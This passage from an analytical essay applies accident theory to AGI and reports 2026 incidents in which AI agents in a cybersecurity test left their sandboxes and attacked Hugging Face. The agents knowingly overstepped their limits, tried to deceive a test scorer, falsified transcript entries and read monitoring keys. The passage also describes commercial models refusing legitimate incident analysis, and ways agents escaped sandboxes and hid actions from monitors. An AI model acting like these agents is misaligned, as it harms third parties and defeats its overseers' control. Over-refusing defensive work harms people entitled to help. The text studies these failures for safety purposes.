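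These two properties correspond closely to the problems of foresight and repair. Complex interactions make a failure hard to predict and lengthen repair time because the fault is hard to diagnose. Tight coupling shortens warning time and leaves few stopgaps. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so when a lecturer falls ill, the department can find a substitute or move the class. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so engineers may understand exactly why it is failing and still be unable to stop the water. Warning can still help. When the Teton dam in the United States failed, a few hours' notice kept the number of deaths low. Another encyclopedia entry, *Normal Accidents*, points out that interacting failures do not cause a normal accident if there is enough time to solve the problem.

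Perrow concluded that people should abandon, shrink or redesign systems that are both complex and tightly coupled and could kill hundreds at once. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this is too pessimistic, though it agrees that adding safety devices can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can instead make a system simpler or loosen its coupling. Lifeboats and boiler safety valves limit harm without anyone having to predict its cause.

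### How an aircraft carrier avoids errors

Some researchers study organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, which they call high-reliability organisations. Their findings support those critics of Ellen who say that people already keep some complicated systems safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), says the researchers' central belief is that a well-designed organisation can be much more rational than its members.

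*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how US Navy crews land aircraft on carriers. Cables catch each aircraft by a hook as it touches down, and crew members must adjust the four engines that control the cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft may tear off the hook, and one set for too light an aircraft may let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments adjust the engines, so only an error in the control tower can affect all four. Up to a dozen people listen to the settings over the ship's communications and speak up if one sounds wrong.

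By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 of these landings and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. The rule for surgeons who have had no deaths gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such losses was below about one in 83,000 landings. Rochlin and colleagues used the recollections of experienced crew across the fleet to estimate that serious errors occurred about once in a million settings.

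Anyone on deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor, must suspend flight operations without asking permission if he sees a serious danger. His superiors may review the decision later, but they will not punish him for being wrong.

This reliability takes constant practice, since almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. After a refit, the crew spends weeks handling a few aircraft at a time before it works at full speed. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risk increase.

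Dulac and colleagues reply that carriers are less tightly coupled than they appear, because in peacetime the crew can delay or divert a landing. Everyone also understands the equipment well, so they argue that the carriers' good record fits Perrow's theory. They add that carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. The *Enterprise* record covers only one kind of error, and *Organizing for Reliability* notes that flight operations may not represent a carrier's work as a whole.

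The space shuttle is a harder case because its engineers did not fully understand it. They knew for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch, but every attempt to prevent this failed, and NASA kept flying. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*. Better predictions of whether foam would fall could not have saved the crew, because the engineers already expected it to fall and had not found a repair.

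### Sagan's test

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared both theories with the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the organisations responsible had plenty of money, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents. Sagan still found several previously unknown near-accidents.

He also examined a 1968 crash in which a bomber carrying nuclear weapons came down near an early-warning radar station at Thule, in Greenland. The bomber had been circling there so that commanders could ask its crew what had happened if they lost contact with the station. If the bomber had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, which could have looked like a Soviet attack.

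In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan says that extra safety devices in complex organisations often create hidden common-cause failures. He also says that tight coupling spreads failures quickly and that members' own interests limit what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. An AGI might not have a career to protect, but parts of it could still learn to hide faults if its designers rewarded them for reporting few faults.

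*Accidents, Normal* concludes that high-reliability theory fares worse in Sagan's comparison, though the entry is sympathetic to Perrow throughout. The evidence also allows a more favourable reading, since none of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion or a war. Either the remaining safeguards were good enough or the country was lucky, and a list of near-accidents cannot show which.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

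Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its computers traded millions of shares by mistake, and it lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the failure in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to an SEC press release (2013), without admitting or denying most of the findings.

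In 2003 Knight stopped using a piece of trading code called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Two years later, programmers moved the function that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order, and did not retest the code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened, Power Peg ran on that server and kept sending orders that had already been filled, turning 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the server. Similarly, a language model may contain signs of an error that do not affect its stated confidence.

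Knight had some warning. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, its computers sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Nobody foresaw the failure, though it was foreseeable. The SEC concluded that a second technician could have found the missed server by checking the installation. On the morning of the failure, anyone who understood the emails would still have had up to 89 minutes to act. Diagnosis was slower than the repair itself would have been. The SEC's order does not give a repair time, but copying the new code to one server would presumably have taken only minutes.

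Once trading had begun, Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system continued to send orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This reactivated the old code, and those servers developed the same fault.

Disconnecting the system from the market would have been an effective stopgap, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do it and no automatic stop. The mistaken trades left Knight with positions worth about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. The account that held them had a $2 million limit. If Knight had programmed the system to stop at that limit, the trading could have ended almost immediately, even if nobody knew the cause.

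Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because a system traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

This accident resembles those Perrow's theory describes, because several faults interacted and the damage spread quickly. But Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. He excludes the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management. By that standard, Knight's was not a normal accident, because ordinary care would probably have prevented it.

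### The second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had months to prevent the second crash of a 737 MAX. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused MCAS, a program that could automatically push the plane's nose down, to do so when it should not have.

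Some people at Boeing foresaw the danger before either crash. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing dismissed employees' concerns about MCAS relying on one sensor. The House Transportation Committee's final report also describes a ten-second test scenario that a Boeing test pilot considered "catastrophic". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

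After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing began to rewrite the software. The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the nose moved down unexpectedly, but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 the FAA's own risk analysis estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash came before the new software was ready.

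The FAA's estimate was specific enough to act on, but it could not give the date of the next crash. The warning time was therefore uncertain, and the FAA could only estimate the chance that a repair would come too late. If crashes happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one during a repair that takes *R* years is

1 − e^(−λ*R*).

If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, there would be one every two years on average. A five-month repair would then carry a 19 per cent chance of another crash before it was finished, and a 16-month repair a 49 per cent chance. The fleet was still small, so the FAA's estimate implied a lower risk than this in the first few months. A crash within five months suggests the estimate was too low, though one crash is weak evidence.

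The actual warning time was less than five months, and the complete repair took much longer. The aircraft was still out of service in March 2020, more than 16 months after the first crash, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). Other problems that emerged later caused some of this delay, so correcting MCAS alone might have been quicker.

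The directive to pilots was a weak stopgap because it relied on a crew to recognise the fault and respond correctly in an emergency. Grounding the fleet would have removed the danger at once. The FAA could have done this from the day of the first crash, but it was expensive, and the FAA did it only after the second. The FAA had foreseen the harm, just as the scanner scheduler had predicted that its timetable would shut out some patients. Unlike the scheduler, the FAA regarded the harm as a failure, but it accepted the risk for as long as it expected the repair to take.

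Hindsight can make an accident look easier to foresee than it was. *Accidents, Normal* describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident and called "an accident waiting to happen" afterward. The entry adds that nobody investigates plants that have the same faults but no accident. Knight's 97 emails stand out partly because we know they mattered.

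### What would be different for an AGI

An AGI could have read all of Knight's emails in less than a second, but it would still have had to recognise that they were important. Suppose that one automatic message in 100,000 indicates a serious fault, and that an AGI flags 99 per cent of those messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Only about one flagged message in 1,000 would indicate a serious fault. The AGI might investigate every flagged message anyway, which no human team could do.

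An AGI might also avoid a dilemma that Perrow found in risky organisations. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, while complex interactions require decisions by people close to the equipment, who can notice small and unexpected faults. An AGI that could read every instrument might combine central control with local knowledge. But if it misunderstood the readings, it could make the same mistake everywhere at once.

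Acting faster would have helped at Knight only if the action was right. An AGI that disconnected the system within a second would have saved nearly all of the money, but one that removed the new code from seven servers as quickly would have lost money faster than the engineers did. Delayed readings could also make an AGI overcorrect. Speed would have mattered less for the 737 MAX, because the FAA already had a forecast and an immediate stopgap. An AGI in the FAA's position would have had to decide that the lives grounding might save justified a few months of lost flights.

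An AGI would probably also be harder to understand than these systems. The SEC could trace Knight's failure through code that people had written, but nobody can yet read a large neural network in the same way. An AGI might also change much more often. Three changes to Knight's trading code over nine years were together enough to cause its failure. A carrier's crew needs weeks of practice after a refit, but an AGI that modified itself every hour would not get that time unless it stopped to test itself.

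Scale adds a further danger, because small operations often escape disaster by luck. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Accidents, Normal* reports that the US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad if other conditions, such as the wind direction or the presence of a crowd nearby, had been different. If each release had a 5 per cent chance of meeting the conditions for a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 17 releases would be 58 per cent. An AGI that ran ten times as many plants equally well might have 170 releases, and a catastrophe would be almost certain.

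Perrow recommends dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest, as fuses protect a freezer from a faulty toaster. Dulac and colleagues warn that people usually choose complicated, tightly coupled designs because these designs do more and work more efficiently. The owners of an AGI divided this way would therefore have to accept a slower and less capable system.

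## Warnings and repairs in the AI incidents of 2026

Dividing a system into modules limits damage only if the modules cannot get around the divisions. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

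OpenAI's technical report includes a timeline of the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyse the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they did not check OpenAI's report or repairs. The evidence for when OpenAI detected and repaired faults therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself. People did most of the detecting and repairing, so the attack is better evidence about today's companies than about what an AGI could do for itself.

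### Two months of warnings

On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get online by breaking into a server that supplied software to many agents. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

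By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around that time, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server, and a security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the alarm to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. They may have found the alarm easy to dismiss because the agents' task was to hack something.

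The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. By 6 July engineers had installed a new server, removed the agents' shared login details and blocked the route they had used to become administrators. Tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new server came online, agents reached the internet through it by a different route. They had a new message board before the end of the day.

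Engineers quickly fixed the faults in the server, but this repair was too narrow. The more general failure was that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways out of their sandboxes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI could have removed the doubtful tasks, but it would have lost some that a better model might solve.

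Training had also strengthened the habit. Some agents received rewards after breaking into parts of their environment, and this kind of probing became more common during at least one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. OpenAI discovered the trend afterwards, when it reviewed the agents' written reasoning. In a post that July, OpenAI described similar behaviour in a persistent model it had used internally. Earlier models stopped at the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it.

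Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some "could have triggered an earlier response", but says this is clearer in hindsight.

### From detection to repair

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. By the next morning agents were extracting confidential data from the company's servers. That afternoon they ran their first command on one of its machines, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters of machines.

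Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process ended their runs. If so, it was luck, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because of the attack, which is how OpenAI learned its agents were responsible, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

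| Incident | Began | Detected | Stopped | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through the first server | By 26 May | Around 26 May, with alarms on 27 June and 5 July | 5 July | New server on 6 July, but agents got round it by 8 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 13 July | OpenAI blocked the test and restricted network access on 20 July |
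| Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July | 19–20 July | OpenAI began rebuilding the affected systems on 20 July |
| A research model gains limited internet access | September | By 20 September | September | Repairs in place by 1 October |

The alarm sounded at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders did not begin to stop the test, as a stopgap, until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker with those might also have been able to interfere with the alarms, in which case one break-in would have disabled two safeguards.

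Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained administrator control with keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not removed the keys or the code.

Shutting down a model can also take longer than expected, because somebody has to know where every copy is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models that led the attack, but on 29 July it shut down another version that it had missed.

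OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor is an AI system that reads a model's reasoning as the model works and looks for signs of cheating or attempts to escape. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If everything worked as planned, staff would have needed about an hour to pause the activity and would have had more than 24 hours.

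This claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it when it already knew what to look for. Earlier detection also might not have been enough, because the alarm on 27 June reached staff two weeks before the attack and they let the test continue. The rule that staff must pause a test unless they can show the alarm is false may therefore matter more than the faster alarm, but it could be burdensome to follow. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, one false alarm for every 10,000 agents would mean several investigations in a single test, and staff might start to treat alarms as routine again.

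OpenAI already had other safeguards that it had left out of the test. One is a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments after the attack, this model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on purpose to measure the most its models could do, and had relied on the sandboxes to make this safe.

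### Agents that knew and carried on

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was not part of their task. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. It considered the email social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security.

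Wijk and colleagues used AI to search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone. Some reasoned that it was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

As with the scanner scheduler, better forecasting would not have stopped these agents, because they already knew they were breaking the rules. A simple way to report problems might have helped with the few that considered reporting, but not with the hundreds of others.

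The investigators could tell what the agents knew because they could read the agents' reasoning. Other parts of the record were less trustworthy. The agents wanted to hide their cheating from the program that scored the test, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted as experiments. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious false entries, but could not rule out subtler ones. If agents also learned to falsify their reasoning, investigators might no longer be able to tell what the agents had foreseen.

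The agents were much worse at predicting how the test worked. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they had found a way to calculate the correct answers without doing the tasks. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. The scorer did not read transcripts, and they could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer, largely to get past this nonexistent check.

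They also forecast their own interruptions poorly. Their working environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next wave of restarts from very little evidence. Another agent, urged by a third, tried to cause a restart and seems to have ended its own run for good. The others then became more careful, backed up their notes and built an automatic system to record each restart.

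When a fault got in the way of their work, the agents could repair it quickly. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Within about an hour, agents had begun signing important messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who wrote them. At least 19 agents adopted the method that day. Even so, one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

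This is unusually direct evidence that AI agents can notice a fault in their own group, design a correction and install it without human help. But the fault was fairly simple, and the correction used a well-known technique. As *If Anyone Builds It* would predict, the agents made no comparable effort to stop the attack itself, which did not hinder their work.

### AI systems among the defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected and analysed the break-in "largely with AI of our own". According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model separates important signals from routine activity in the company's security data, and several signals together revealed the break-in. In its first public statement, OpenAI jointly credited Hugging Face's security team and its agents with stopping the activity.

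These systems detected an attack already under way, which is easier than predicting one. The attackers spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to a company timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Still, Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that AI agents reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and worked out the damage in hours instead of days.

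The commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to do the work because their safety controls treated data from a real attack as potentially harmful. The company switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers. Controls meant to prevent harm had hindered the repair, and a company without a second model ready would have lost more time.

Wijk and colleagues depended on AI too, since many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, read the records. The model made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would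 have noticed. An AGI that investigated its own failures would have a more severe version of this problem.

OpenAI has since added monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes classifiers that check this activity at every word or word fragment the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Like Gnosis, the network that detects wrong answers from hidden states, these classifiers might find a problem that does not appear in the model's output.

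### A warning before release

OpenAI had more control over the timing when it identified a danger in a model it had not yet released. By 18 August it had determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

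Unlike Knight Capital's engineers, the developer of an AI model can choose the warning time if the danger arises only when the public can use the model. It can delay the release until the repair is ready, whether that takes a week or a year.

But a model can also do harm before its release. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. If Astra had escaped during the tests that revealed its abilities, a warning about them would have come too late.

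The warning also described what Astra was able to do, without predicting whether it would do it. Developers can use tests of ability to decide how strong a sandbox needs to be, but to predict which agents will try to leave it, they also need to know something about the agents' character and circumstances. The warning also came from OpenAI rather than from Astra itself.

### What OpenAI repaired during its pauses

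After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used pauses as stopgaps. It first halted some of the work that let its most advanced models run code on its research computers. In an August post, it acknowledged that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay. It also stopped part of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, the company strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

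The pause was only partial. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 August the largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI wanted the smaller runs to provide evidence about its safeguards and the models' behaviour. This was a sensible compromise, because a complete stop would have prevented some of the tests that the repair required, but continuing the smaller runs left some risk in place while the company worked.

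In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so the earlier repairs had evidently not closed every route. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. The company announced on 23 October that the pause had ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

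During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents found previously unknown flaws in other people's software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. These let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed the software, restricted its networks further, and improved its monitoring and its methods for shutting agents down.

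Of the 2026 events described here, this exercise comes closest to an AI system foreseeing a failure in time for a repair. The agents found specific flaws before anyone was known to have used them for harm, and described them in enough detail for engineers to act. But people decided to hold the exercise, told the agents what to look for, and judged when the repairs were sufficient.

That last judgement is difficult because nobody can count undiscovered flaws. One way to estimate their number is to have two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The two lists contain 25 different flaws, leaving about 5 to find. But if both teams are copies of the same model, they will tend to find and miss the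 same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

OpenAI said only that it had not found a route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would detect.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Its developers fixed the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they did not release a new version, so users went without the fix for more than six months. Greater intelligence could have shortened the delay only by showing the developers that the fix was urgent.

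On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI had been searching its records since July for unauthorised activity by its agents, and by 22 October it had told more than 100 organisations about such activity.
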